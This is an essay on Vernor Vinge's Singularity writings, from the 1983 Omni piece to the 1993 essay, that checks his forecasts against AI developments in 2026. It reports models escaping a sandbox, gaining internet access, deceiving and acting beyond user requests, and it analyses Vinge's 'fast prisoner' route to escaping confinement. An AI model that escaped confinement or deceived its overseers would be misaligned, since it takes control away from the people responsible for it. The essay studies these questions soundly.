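# Vernor Vinge's "The Coming Technological Singularity" (1993) and its 1983 forerunner

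## The origins of the idea and the 1983 Omni piece

Vernor Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) is an essay about what would follow if people created minds more intelligent than their own. Vinge wrote it for VISION-21, a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute sponsored in March 1993. He argued that technology would soon produce superhuman intelligence, whether in a machine, a network or an augmented person, and that existing models of the future would then stop working. He called this event the Singularity. He had published a short version of the idea in 1983 in *Omni*, an American magazine of science and science fiction.

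Vinge (1944–2024) taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University until 2000, when he retired to write full-time. He had been selling science fiction since 1965, much of it about where computers and other technologies might lead. When NASA invited him to speak, he looked for people who had had the idea before him. The two he quoted at length were the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, who was reporting a conversation with John von Neumann, and the British statistician I. J. Good.

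### Von Neumann's "essential singularity"

Von Neumann, a founder of game theory and modern computing, died in February 1957. Ulam (1958), a friend of 25 years, recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology and the changes in how people live in his memorial article for the American Mathematical Society, *John von Neumann 1903-1957*. He wrote that humanity seemed to be nearing "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which life could not go on in its familiar form.

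Von Neumann is credited with the word on the basis of that one sentence, and the wording may be Ulam's. Just before it, Ulam quotes von Neumann directly on the chance that humanity will lose its curiosity about science, but he gives the sentence about the singularity without quotation marks or a date. In a letter to the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, Ulam (1957) described his first draft as "written in haste", though he expected to have time for changes. Vinge introduced the sentence as a paraphrase but then wrote that von Neumann "even uses the term". Smart (2001) suggested in *What is the Singularity?*, a short history of the idea, that von Neumann may have been the first to use the word this way, and referred readers to Vinge for the evidence.

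"Essential singularity" is a technical term from complex analysis, the study of functions of complex numbers, and both men would have known its meaning. Some functions break down at a point in an orderly way. For example, 1/*z* grows without limit as *z* approaches zero. The function e^(1/*z*) has an essential singularity at zero. In any neighbourhood of zero, however small, it comes arbitrarily close to every complex number, so its values near zero do not indicate a value at zero. A page later, Ulam borrowed another term from the same field when he wrote that von Neumann's deep knowledge of history shaped his forecasts by "a sort of analytic continuation". Analytic continuation extends a function beyond the region where it is first known, but it cannot reach a singularity. Ulam did not connect the two terms, but together they come close to what Vinge later meant.

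Vinge thought von Neumann was still talking about normal progress, whereas for Vinge "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity". Progress without it would bring a glut of technical riches that people never properly absorbed, a future he associated with Gunther Stent's 1969 book *The Coming of the Golden Age*. He returned to the point in a 2001 interview with the science-fiction magazine *Locus*, quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry on *Singularity*. Both men expected a situation that nobody could know in advance, but von Neumann expected it because technology would become so advanced, and Vinge because technology would create something smarter than a human.

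Ulam's sentence supports this reading because it doesn't mention thinking machines, but it is weak evidence of von Neumann's own views. He spent part of his last years on a theory of automata and took a close interest in the nervous system, so he could have had machine intelligence in mind without Ulam recording it.

### Good's intelligence explosion

Good proposed a cause, which is missing from Ulam's sentence. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) wrote that once people had designed a good enough machine, they could use it to design a better one, and an "explosion" would follow. Machines would take over all the problems of science and technology. The result might be a utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled matters, and Good thought the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings.

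His later paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), has the version that Vinge quoted. It runs in four steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. An "intelligence explosion" would then follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

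Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He thought it more probable than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century.

The third step follows almost directly from the definition. A machine that outdoes any single designer might not outdo a large team of them, but the word "far" in the definition is meant to cover that difference. The fourth step also depends on how the gains change from one machine to the next. If each gain is half the previous one, the total never exceeds twice the first gain, and there is no explosion. If each gain is at least as large as the last, the total grows without limit. Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" occur, but the definition of an ultraintelligent machine does not settle which of these cases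 would hold.

Under the proviso, people are to learn from the machine how to control it, but they can rely on its advice only if it is already docile. In 1959 Good had given the job of controlling the machine to its designers, who were to choose its aim, but by 1965 he had given part of that job to the machine itself.

Vinge complained that Good had captured the essence of the runaway but had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. He wrote that people could no more use such a machine as a tool than rabbits, robins or chimpanzees can use people. The complaint fits the 1965 passage that Vinge quoted. It is less fair to Good's earlier work, because Good had named extermination as one of two outcomes in a 1959 report, which Vinge's list of sources does not include.

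### From "Bookworm, Run!" to a panel in 1982

Vinge came to the idea through fiction. His story "Bookworm, Run!" (*Analog*, March 1966) is about a chimpanzee to whom experimenters have given human intelligence and a link from his brain to a computer database. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, Vinge (2005) described it as an early story of intelligence amplification (IA), his label for reaching superhuman intelligence by joining people to computers and networks. The earliest story he knew of about amplifying a mind by connecting a brain to a computer was Poul Anderson's "Kings Who Die" (1962).

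The chimpanzee only reaches the human level, but the same change in a human being would produce a character whose thoughts the author cannot think. Vinge later described nearly the same difficulty in *Omni*. In 1993 he listed the story among the works through which "recognition of the cataclysm spread" from the 1960s to the 1980s. The others were *The Tale of the Big Computer* by the Swedish physicist Hannes Alfvén, Greg Bear's story "Blood Music" and the *Omni* piece itself.

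"True Names" (1981) made Vinge's reputation, according to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Vinge, Vernor*. The novella follows hackers who meet in a shared virtual world and face a colleague who wants absolute power over the real world. Salon (1999) credited it with anticipating online life three years before William Gibson's *Neuromancer*. In his 1993 argument about the Singularity, Vinge cited it on a narrower point, the far-fetched possibility of a human-equivalent mind running on hardware too weak for human speed, an artificial being who is "literally slow".

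The idea took its later form in 1982. Almost two decades later, Vinge told *Locus* that it had occurred to him on a scientific panel that if people ever got a human-equivalent intelligence, things would very soon be very different. Humans would no longer provide the creative impetus, so what followed would be "in some sense unknowable". He remembered this as the first time he used the phrase "technological singularity". His recollection is the only first-hand account. Smart also gives 1982, and the dictionary's editors, who ask readers to send in earlier examples, have found no printed use in this sense before 1983.

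Vinge's reason for expecting an unknowable future goes beyond anything in Ulam's sentence. Forecasters can partly predict future technology because they share the abilities and, roughly, the wants of the people who will invent it. They would lose that basis for prediction if a better mind did the inventing, though how much they could still predict is debatable. A weak chess player cannot predict a grandmaster's moves but can predict who will win, and someone who knew what a superior mind wanted might forecast its effects just as loosely. Vinge's qualifier "in some sense" allows for this possibility.

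### What the Omni piece claimed

The piece appeared on page 10 of the January 1983 issue, under the heading "First Word", and ran to about 900 words by Vinge's count. Josh Calder later scanned the page, and the blogger who writes as Socrates posted the scan online. *When Vernor Vinge Coined the Technological Singularity* (Socrates, 2012) presents the piece as the first use of the term in its modern sense. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction reproduces the five sentences that contain the core of the argument.

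Vinge began by predicting that "we will soon create intelligences greater than our own." Good had written of a machine, but Vinge's word "intelligences" covers altered humans as well as computers.

When this happens, he went on, history will have reached "a kind of singularity", a transition as impenetrable as "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". In general relativity, the equations break down and produce infinities at that centre, so physicists cannot use them to calculate what happens there. The comparison is about the limits of prediction and does not require intelligence, or anything else, to become infinite. Vinge made this explicit in 2005, when he explained that a singularity in mathematics is a place where some regularity is lost, "not necessarily a place where anything becomes infinite". By then he had also softened the claim, describing what lies beyond as "less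 knowable/predictable than before", whereas in 1983 he had expected the world to pass "far beyond our understanding".

In the remaining sentences, Vinge said he believed the singularity already haunted a number of his fellow writers, because it made realistic extrapolation to an interstellar future impossible. Stories of starships and galactic empires usually take place centuries from now, with people much like the reader still in charge. If greater intelligences arrive long before starships do, that setting is unrealistic. An author who wanted to set a story more than a century ahead therefore needed "a nuclear war in between" to set technology back and delay the singularity, along with enough progress afterwards to keep the world intelligible.

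This is weak evidence for the prediction. Writers who followed the trends in technology found it hard to see past a certain point, but they could have been wrong about the trends. It does contain the passage's only number. If a realistic story set more than a century ahead needs a war to hold progress back, then without a war the singularity should arrive within about a century of 1983, or by the 2080s.

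Vinge told *Locus* that almost all his science fiction since then had dealt with the problem. In the novel *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), travellers who have skipped ahead in time inside stasis fields find an Earth empty of people. They can only guess at what happened, possibly a singularity, so Vinge never has to describe it. In a short afterword he called a clean vanishing of the human race very unlikely, and likened it to the silence that astronomers find across the sky. For *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992) he changed the laws of physics. Superhuman minds can exist only in the outer regions of the novel's galaxy, which leaves room for human-level characters elsewhere without requiring a nuclear war.

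### Who coined the term, and when

Two mistakes about this history are common. One is to say that the 1993 essay introduced the word "singularity", as the website Afflictor does. Robin Hanson's *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* comes close to the same mistake by calling the 1993 essay Vinge's first article on the idea, though Hanson knew that Vinge had been speaking about it in the 1980s. The other mistake is to date the *Omni* piece ten years late. History of Information's *Vernor Vinge Predicts "The Singularity"* places it in January 1993, two months before the NASA symposium. It also gives the title of the 1993 essay as "What is the Singularity?", which is the heading of the essay's first part.

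The 1993 essay's list of sources dates the *Omni* piece to January 1983, and in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* Vinge called it "my first in-print fling at the Singularity". Other writers had picked up the word before 1993. In Marc Stiegler's story "The Gentle Seduction" (*Analog*, April 1989), one character asks another whether she has heard of Singularity and credits the notion to Vinge. The explanation that follows describes technology changing so fast that trying to keep up overwhelms people. This is closer to Ulam's sentence than to Vinge's definition, so the two meanings were already being mixed.

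Ulam had applied the word "singularity" to human history in print in 1958, so Vinge can claim credit only for the narrower sense, in which the creation of greater-than-human intelligence causes the break.

The *Omni* passage gives the timing only as "soon", where the essay gives a window of 2005 to 2030, and it names none of the essay's four paths to superhuman intelligence. The only remedy it offers is for novelists, who could write a nuclear war into their plots. Vinge considered everyone else's prospects in the essay, which he subtitled *How to Survive in the Post-Human Era*.

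## The 1993 essay on how and when superhuman intelligence would arrive

Vinge described four ways people might create greater-than-human intelligence. He saw this variety as a reason to be confident that it would happen, since only one of them had to succeed.

### The four paths

On the first path, people build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. Most controversy about AI at the time was over whether a machine could equal a person. Vinge thought that if it could, people would almost certainly build something more intelligent soon afterwards. At the very least, they could run the same program on a faster computer.

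The second path is a large computer network that "wakes up" together with its users. Vinge saw an early hint of this in USENET, a worldwide system of discussion groups. He thought the computer systems of the day would have collapsed under their own complexity if their administrators hadn't had help from its "group mind". Broderick (2001), in *Excerpts from The Spike*, dismissed the idea that the world's telephone network would come alive once it grew dense enough. That objection is weaker against Vinge's version, in which millions of the parts are people who can already think. But Vinge didn't explain how anyone would distinguish an awakened network from a large, well-informed crowd.

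On the third path, the interface between a person and a computer becomes so intimate that, Vinge wrote, the user might reasonably be considered superhumanly intelligent. On the fourth, biologists find ways to improve the human brain itself. Vinge said little about this path and later lost interest in it. In *The Technological Singularity*, Vinge (2010) replaced it with "Digital Gaia", a world full of tiny networked sensors and processors, and remarked that in this context biological life "doesn't have legs".

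In 1993 Vinge wrote that the first three paths depended in large part on better computer hardware. In notes he added in 2003, printed in his *Technological Singularity* (2013), he said that the fourth did too, though indirectly. This weakens his argument that having four paths makes success much more likely than having one, because the paths are not independent and a stall in hardware would hold back all four.

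### Intelligence amplification as the easier road

Vinge knew that most people pictured an AI project when they thought about superhuman intelligence. He used much of the essay to argue for intelligence amplification (IA), which covers the network and interface paths, and thought it was very likely a much easier way to get there. He reasoned that evolution had already solved the hardest development problems in humans, so adding to a working mind ought to be easier than first finding out what people are and then building machines that are all of that.

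He also thought IA was already under way, mostly without its developers noticing. He counted any improvement in people's access to information as a small increase over natural intelligence. He wrote that someone with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get the top score on any existing written intelligence test.

Among other research projects, Vinge proposed letting human-computer teams enter chess tournaments. Programs could already beat almost all human players, and he wanted to know how much better a person could do with a program's help. He hoped the competition would encourage research on intelligence amplification (IA), as letting computers enter tournaments had done for AI. By 2003 the grandmaster Garry Kasparov had developed "advanced chess", in which both players use computers, but as far as Vinge knew, general tournaments still did not admit such teams. Chess programs have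 since become far stronger than any grandmaster, and a human partner now adds little to the best of them.

In his 2003 notes, Vinge wrote that when he reread Good's 1965 paper, he found that Good had also proposed human-computer chess teams. Good had treated a partnership between people and machines as a possible interim step towards the ultraintelligent machine, and in chess, at least, it was one.

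Vinge also proposed groupware, software that helps a team work together over a local network. He suggested treating the team as a "combination organism" and inventing something like rules of order for it, so that members could contribute their expertise without their egos getting in the way. He meant this for projects, not politics, where the software would only entrench whoever wrote the rules. The Internet was the same idea applied worldwide. He thought the Internet was progressing faster than anything else on his list and might bring about the Singularity first.

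The boldest proposals were for direct links to the nervous system. Researchers could already connect nerves to silicon, which was useful for artificial limbs. Vinge thought that a link into the brain carrying only 100 bits per second would greatly help stroke victims. He also thought people might learn to use such a link even if the electrodes were not precisely placed. A connection to the optic nerve might carry a million bits per second, but it would require knowing the fine structure of the visual system and placing a huge number of electrodes exactly. Adding a new high-speed channel alongside the existing senses would be harder still. He suggested experiments on animal embryos, whose brains could grow around the electrodes.

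These difficulties count against his claim that IA would be easier than AI. IA was appealing because nobody would have to work out how the mind is built, but building a fast connection to the brain would require a good deal of that knowledge. AI turned out not to need it. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, explains the current method in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Developers first train a model to predict text (pretraining), then use reinforcement learning, in which the model improves by trial and error, to teach it to solve problems, write code and act as an assistant. Neither stage requires a theory of what people are, and AI has advanced further than the other three paths.

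Vinge had hoped that IA would also be safer, since people would take part in the change instead of watching it. After going through his proposals, he admitted he was sure only that they deserved consideration and might give people more options. One of his informal reviewers had pointed out that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". Because humans have a long evolutionary history of deadly competition, a mind built from scratch might be more benign than an amplified human one. This comparison assumes that a built mind would not pick up human habits from its makers, which is doubtful for a model that learned from human writing.

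Vinge did not abandon IA over this. In 2005 he suggested encouraging public research and spreading the benefits to as many people as possible, so that a few would not get far ahead of everyone else. In 2010 he thought that most of the danger would come from a sudden change and that gradual IA might be manageable.

### The dates

The essay contains two forecasts that people often treat as one. In the abstract, Vinge predicted that people would have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence "within thirty years", which meant by March 2023. In the body, he predicted that superhuman intelligence would actually be created within thirty years, and added, "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030."

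He added the second forecast because the writer Charles Platt had complained to him that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like this for thirty years. A forecast of "thirty years from now" can move forward each time someone repeats it, so it never has to come true. Vinge called this a "relative-time ambiguity" and fixed it by naming calendar years. In 2003 he still thought the range reasonable, and when friends asked in 2010 whether the world was on schedule, he gave the same dates. By then he was calling the Singularity the most likely *non-catastrophic* outcome, so the forecast did not cover a future in which a war or some other disaster came first.

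The two forecasts are compatible if Vinge expected the event by 2023 and would have been surprised only if it came after 2030. He gave no probabilities. Later in the essay, he wrote that he would sometimes be more comfortable contemplating these events from a thousand years away "instead of twenty", which suggests that he expected them around 2013, earlier than either date.

Vinge based the window mainly on the steady improvement of computer hardware, and on estimates of how much more it had to improve to reach hardware parity, the point at which computers match the raw processing power of a human brain. He drew these estimates from a workshop called "How We Will Build a Machine that Thinks", which the supercomputer maker Thinking Machines Corporation held in August 1992. As the title suggests, the participants generally agreed that minds could exist outside biology, but they disagreed about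 how much processing power the brain has.

A minority thought the largest computers of 1992 were within a factor of a thousand of the human brain's computing power. Most accepted the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate that parity was ten to forty years away. Others suspected that a single neuron does far more computing than most researchers believed, so the gap might be as large as a factor of ten billion.

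Vinge did not convert these opinions to a common scale. The table below does, assuming that computing power doubles every 18 months.

| Opinion at the workshop | Gap in 1992 | Time to close it | Parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic minority | up to 1,000 times | up to 15 years | by 2007 |
| Majority, following Moravec | about 100 to 100 million times | 10 to 40 years | 2002 to 2032 |
| Pessimistic minority | up to 10 billion times | up to 50 years | as late as 2042 |

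Vinge's window of 2005 to 2030 is the majority's range with two or three years cut from each end. This is odd, because he also expected the software to be tricky and thought self-aware machines would probably need hardware substantially more powerful than a brain. If parity came only in 2032, superhuman machines could hardly arrive by 2030, so he must have expected parity well before the end of Moravec's range.

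A talk he gave in San Diego in February 1995 supports this reading. By Broderick's account, the optimists argued that hardware only a hundred or a thousand times better would be enough, which gave a date between 2005 and 2030. If performance doubled every 18 months, machines would by 2010 have been a thousand times better than those of 1995, leaving twenty years for the software or for slower progress in hardware.

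Vinge gave a longer horizon in an interview with *Wired*, *Singular Visionary* (Kelly), which Elon University dates to 1995 in its database of predictions. Kevin Kelly asked how far he would travel in a time machine. Vinge chose fifty years ahead, because if he was right the Singularity would have happened by then, and if he was wrong people would probably know why. Fifty years from 1995 is 2045, which is later than even the pessimists' 2042. This doesn't contradict the window, since he was choosing a date by which the question would be settled rather than the date he thought most likely.

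### What would have shown him wrong

Vinge took seriously the possibility that the Singularity would never happen, and he cited two critics of machine intelligence. The philosopher John Searle had argued in 1980 that running a program is not enough for understanding. The physicist Roger Penrose had argued in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) that human thought goes beyond what any computer can do, and he looked for the explanation in physics that nobody yet understood.

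In the 1995 talk Vinge replied to Penrose that if neurons do use some unknown physics, and there is nothing mystical about it, engineers can learn to use it too, though this might take a few extra decades. This is a good answer to Penrose but doesn't answer Searle, whose argument would apply to any program on any computer. Searle's argument challenges the word "awake" in the description of the first path, but it weakens the forecast less than Vinge implied. A program that understands nothing might still do better science than people, and progress would speed up just the same.

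Vinge also gave an observable sign of failure, which was that hardware improvement might level off in the early 2000s if the critics were right or if the brain was ten orders of magnitude ahead. On the table's assumption, a gap that large only delays parity until 2042, but Vinge thought the Singularity might then never come because each generation of chips is harder to design than the last. Without more intelligent machines to automate the design work, engineers would eventually be unable to continue the trend. People would be left with very powerful hardware on which nothing ever woke up, much like the golden age that Stent had predicted.

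Computing power did not level off. Individual processors stopped getting much faster in the mid-2000s because of heat, but manufacturers kept raising total power by running many processors in parallel. In 2010 Vinge noted that the largest machines had passed a thousand trillion operations per second and that hardware still seemed to be following Moravec's projection.

In his 2003 notes, Vinge wrote that the essay had missed the strongest argument against the Singularity, namely that people might have the hardware but be unable to organise it. He expressed this as a half-joking counterpart to Moore's law, the observation that computing power doubles at a steady rate. In his version, the best possible software improves only with the logarithm of the hardware's power. Each doubling of that power then adds a fixed amount to what software can do, so if hardware grows exponentially, software improves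 only linearly.

Vinge (2007), in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, described how such a failure would look. Large software projects would collapse in increasingly spectacular ways, buyers would stop wanting faster chips that nobody could exploit, and manufacturers would slow down even though physics still allowed improvement. He called this the "Age of Failed Dreams". In 2003 he had named one possible way out, which was to borrow from biology and teach machines instead of programming them, a description that current AI models come close to fitting.

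### The signs he expected on the way

If the Singularity was coming, Vinge expected critics of machine intelligence to get good press at least until hardware was as powerful as the human brain. Automation would then take over higher and higher-level jobs. Programs for symbolic mathematics and computer-aided design had already removed much of the drudgery from technical work, and he thought that a smaller and smaller elite was doing the truly productive work. Eventually, he expected, the old predictions of mass technological unemployment would come true.

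Vinge also expected ideas to spread faster. When he began writing, a new idea might take decades to reach the wider culture, but by 1993 the delay seemed more like eighteen months. He conceded that it might seem shorter only because he was losing his imagination with age.

Neither sign is strong evidence for the Singularity. Better software could automate many professional jobs without exceeding human intelligence, and faster communication alone would spread ideas more quickly. The signs are more useful for testing whether Vinge was wrong, because a long period in which automation stopped reaching higher-level jobs would have counted against his prediction.

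### The window in December 2026

The thirty years ended in March 2023, and the window has four years left. Whether the event has already happened depends on what "greater than human intelligence" means, and Vinge used the phrase in several ways.

If superhuman intelligence means outperforming people at particular intellectual tasks, machines have achieved it, and no longer only at games. In November 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that settled how the work of multiplying two large tables of numbers grows with their size, a problem researchers had studied for decades. Many of them had expected a different answer, according to Andreas Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (November 2026).

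If superhuman intelligence means a person and a computer that together outperform an unaided person, then it existed before Vinge wrote the essay, as his own example of a PhD with a workstation shows. That definition is too weak to mark the end of an era.

By 2007 he was using a much stricter definition, under which the new minds surpass humans "in every intellectual and creative dimension". AI has not met this one. The best evidence comes from AI research itself, where developers have strong reasons to hand over whatever work they can. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reported the company's estimate for its model Claude in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised the work in August. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so the exact number deserves some caution. But if Claude were better than the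 company's researchers at everything, it would probably lead more than a quarter of their work.

The same figures bear on a reading closer to the essay's main idea, that the new intelligence matters because it replaces people as the driver of progress. This replacement has begun but is far from complete. In December 2026 Kaplan still described self-improvement without human oversight as something AI developers must avoid. The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is fast enough that the situation could be quite different before 2030, but two measurements are a poor basis for a forecast.

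As for whether any computer is "awake", there is no agreed test, and none of this evidence settles it.

### Hardware or algorithms

Vinge's dates have held up better than his reason for them. He based the dates largely on hardware, but Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. The forum user backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, pointed to a clarification that this total includes reinforcement learning, so it does not omit a large part of the computing.

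A change of method can substantially improve AI capabilities, as OpenAI's models show. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compared GPT-4o with the later o3. After pretraining, the two were about equally good at predicting text, but GPT-4o scored 127 on a general measure of capability and o3 scored 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI capability and attributed it to reasoning models such as o3. Extrapolating a smooth hardware curve would not have predicted when this acceleration would happen.

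Better data has mattered as well. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on every combination of methods and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the computing needed for a given result by a factor of 12, and better models cut it by a factor of 3.7. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44. Hardware that doubled in power every 18 months would have improved 16-fold over the same six years. The experiment used small training runs and fairly easy tests, so the ratio between the two gains may differ for the largest models. Much of the new data came from broader collection and better filtering of text from the web. The Internet therefore helped produce more intelligent machines, as Vinge expected, but it did so by supplying training text rather than by becoming intelligent itself.

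Hardware still matters. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) discusses algorithms that help little in small training runs but a lot in large ones. In a made-up example, a technique makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations and 4 times as efficient at 10^25. Some apparent algorithmic progress therefore depends on having more computing power, although Davidson guesses that the effect is small given how AI companies probably measure their progress. Kaplan also called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. If hardware had levelled off in the early 2000s, many of these algorithms would have been of little use, but nobody could have predicted from Moravec's curve when researchers would find them.

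## The 1993 essay on the end of the human era and the limits of confinement

Vinge argued that progress would be much faster once a superhuman intelligence was driving it, and he saw no reason why that progress would not include the creation of still more intelligent minds "on a still-shorter time scale". He reached this conclusion by comparing how quickly animals, people and machines can solve problems. Good had reached a similar conclusion in 1965 from his definition of an ultraintelligent machine.

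### The runaway

Animals adapt and sometimes invent things, but often no faster than natural selection can work. Natural selection tests a change in the world, through the number of offspring its carriers leave. People can simulate a change in their heads first and drop it if it seems likely to fail, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. Vinge thought that machines running such simulations at much higher speeds would open a period as different from the human past as humans are from the lower animals. He expected that developments once thought to be "a million years" away, if they came at all, would probably happen in the next century.

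Vinge called the process in which machines design their successors "an exponential runaway", but ever shorter design times imply growth faster than exponential. Suppose the first machine takes two years to design its successor, and each later machine takes half as long as the one before. The whole series then finishes within four years, however many machines it contains. If every machine took two years and improved on the last by the same factor, growth would be exponential and people would have longer to react.

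The comparison with natural selection also suggests what could slow the process down. A simulation can replace a trial in the world only if it is accurate, and making it accurate takes observation and experiment. A faster mind could finish a mathematical proof sooner, but it would still have to wait for a crop to grow or a chip factory to be built. In his 1998 replies to a group of critics, Vinge called the sudden acceleration a plausible side effect of superintelligence and inferred it mostly by analogy with past progress. He still expected a very fast transition, though he hoped for a slow one because it would be "ever so much safer".

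### The end of the human era

The essay's abstract predicts that shortly after people have the means to create superhuman intelligence, "the human era will be ended." This claim is about who drives events and does not necessarily mean that everyone dies. Vinge could describe the following month or two, or day or two, only by analogy, and he chose the rise of humankind. Many other species survived it, but their future came to depend on what people did. He listed humanity's physical extinction as one possibility, and in 1998 he described his singularity as a limited notion that unfortunately "does not preclude side-effects such as the destruction of humanity".

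Vinge thought the event that set off the Singularity might surprise even the researchers responsible. He imagined one of them protesting, "But all our previous models were catatonic! We were just tweaking some parameters...." He foresaw many false starts in software, after which nobody would expect much from another small adjustment. He also thought hardware would probably surpass the brain before the software worked, so the first successful program would have ample computing power.

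AI's abilities grew over years rather than leaping from inert to superhuman overnight, and companies measured them along the way. But developers still cannot be sure what a more capable model will do, which is a milder form of the surprise Vinge expected. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) proposed that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement-learning run before continuing it. The company conceded that such documents would be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because of "the emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability".

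### The argument from competition

"But if the technological Singularity can happen, it will," Vinge wrote. He thought progress would continue even if every government understood the threat and was terrified of it. Frank Herbert's novel *Dune* has a law against building "a machine in the form of the mind of man". Vinge thought real laws of this kind would fail because every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage. A country that banned such advances would only ensure that someone else got them first.

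This argument works best when the gains go to whoever moves first and the dangers fall on other people, because each competitor then does better by going ahead, whatever the rest do. But Vinge also thought that nobody could control the result, so the winner would be in as much danger as the losers. A competitor who believed this would prefer everyone to stop, and would go ahead only for fear that the others were doing so. An agreement could work among such competitors if they could check on one another. Vinge did not explain why governments in deadly fear could not arrange such an agreement.

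In the 1998 replies, Vinge described how badly things could go without an agreement. He imagined two states with military programs to build a superintelligence, each convinced that whoever finished first would win a final victory. They spy on each other with better and better technology, and as the race comes down to its final hours, both take very big chances. Vinge wrote that this "might be a real extinction event".

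Events in 2026 partly tested the argument. OpenAI stopped some of its work on safety grounds twice, in August and in September. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the August pause followed an unreleased model's escape from its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it during testing. The company halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold for longer, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

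In late September OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026), Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and would go beyond what users had asked without checking with them. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026) reported that Altman, the company's chief executive, accepted that the shift towards safety would have drawbacks but thought it worthwhile.

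None of this would have happened if competition made all restraint impossible. But these were delays, and OpenAI announced a later version in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026). Earlier, in February 2026, its rival Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026). In June, Anthropic called for a global pause, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) noted. The two decisions are consistent if Anthropic thought a pause was worthwhile only when its rivals paused too.

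OpenAI's leaders made a similar argument in a post summarised in *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). They warned that a company holding back alone can lose ground to competitors. They wanted shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, with developers having to show adequate safeguards at each threshold. Constantin reports in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (2026) that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wanted a waiver from US antitrust law so that companies could coordinate.

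Both companies therefore accepted Vinge's premise about competition but hoped to escape his conclusion by acting together. OpenAI's proposal did not specify where the first threshold would be or how a developer would pass it. The pauses are good evidence that a leading company can withstand stopping for a few weeks. Vinge's argument depends on whether one could do so for years while others continued, which is a much harder question.

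### The fast prisoner

If nobody could prevent superhuman intelligence, people might still try to confine it. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, had proposed this in *Engines of Creation* (1986). By Vinge's account, Drexler agreed that superhuman intelligences were coming soon and threatened the human status quo, but thought people could confine them with physical barriers or built-in rules, then examine and safely use their results. Vinge called this Good's ultraintelligent machine "with a dose of caution", and argued that confinement was "intrinsically impractical".

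Vinge responds to the idea of physical confinement with a thought experiment. If you were shut in your house, with only limited data access to masters outside who thought a million times more slowly than you, he argues, then over years of your own time you could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set you free.

At that speed, a year for the prisoner lasts about 32 seconds outside, and a plan that took five years to prepare would be ready in under three minutes. Vinge thought such a mind would probably burn out in a few weeks of outside time, but three weeks outside would be about 57,000 years for the prisoner. That is hard to reconcile with his remark elsewhere in the essay that a mind of fixed capacity would resemble "a repeating tape loop" after a few thousand years. The prisoner would reach that age in a day or two of outside time, though it could escape long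 before then.

Thinking faster gives the prisoner more time to think but no extra information. If a keeper takes ten minutes to answer a question, the prisoner waits 19 years for the reply. It can learn about the outside world only as fast as its keepers tell it things, and most of its planning would rest on guesses about them.

Vinge also assumed that the prisoner wants to leave and that the keepers will act on advice they cannot fully check. The second assumption is reasonable, because there is little point in building such a machine and then ignoring it. In a revised version of the essay, Vinge wrote only that the prisoner could find "a way to escape". The original wording is better because it identifies the weak point, which is that the keepers themselves free the prisoner when they use its advice.

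They could reduce the risk by accepting only answers that are easy to check, such as a mathematical proof that a simple program can verify. They would then have to reject most business plans and medical advice, and any software too complicated to inspect. This kind of confinement might hold for quite a long time, but it would make the machine considerably less useful.

Confinement has failed with AI systems much less capable than the one Vinge imagined. In September 2026 OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access, which prompted the precautions in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The incident shows that a model can get past a barrier without thinking a million times faster than the people confining it, though one failure does not show that every barrier must fail.

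### Rules built into the mind

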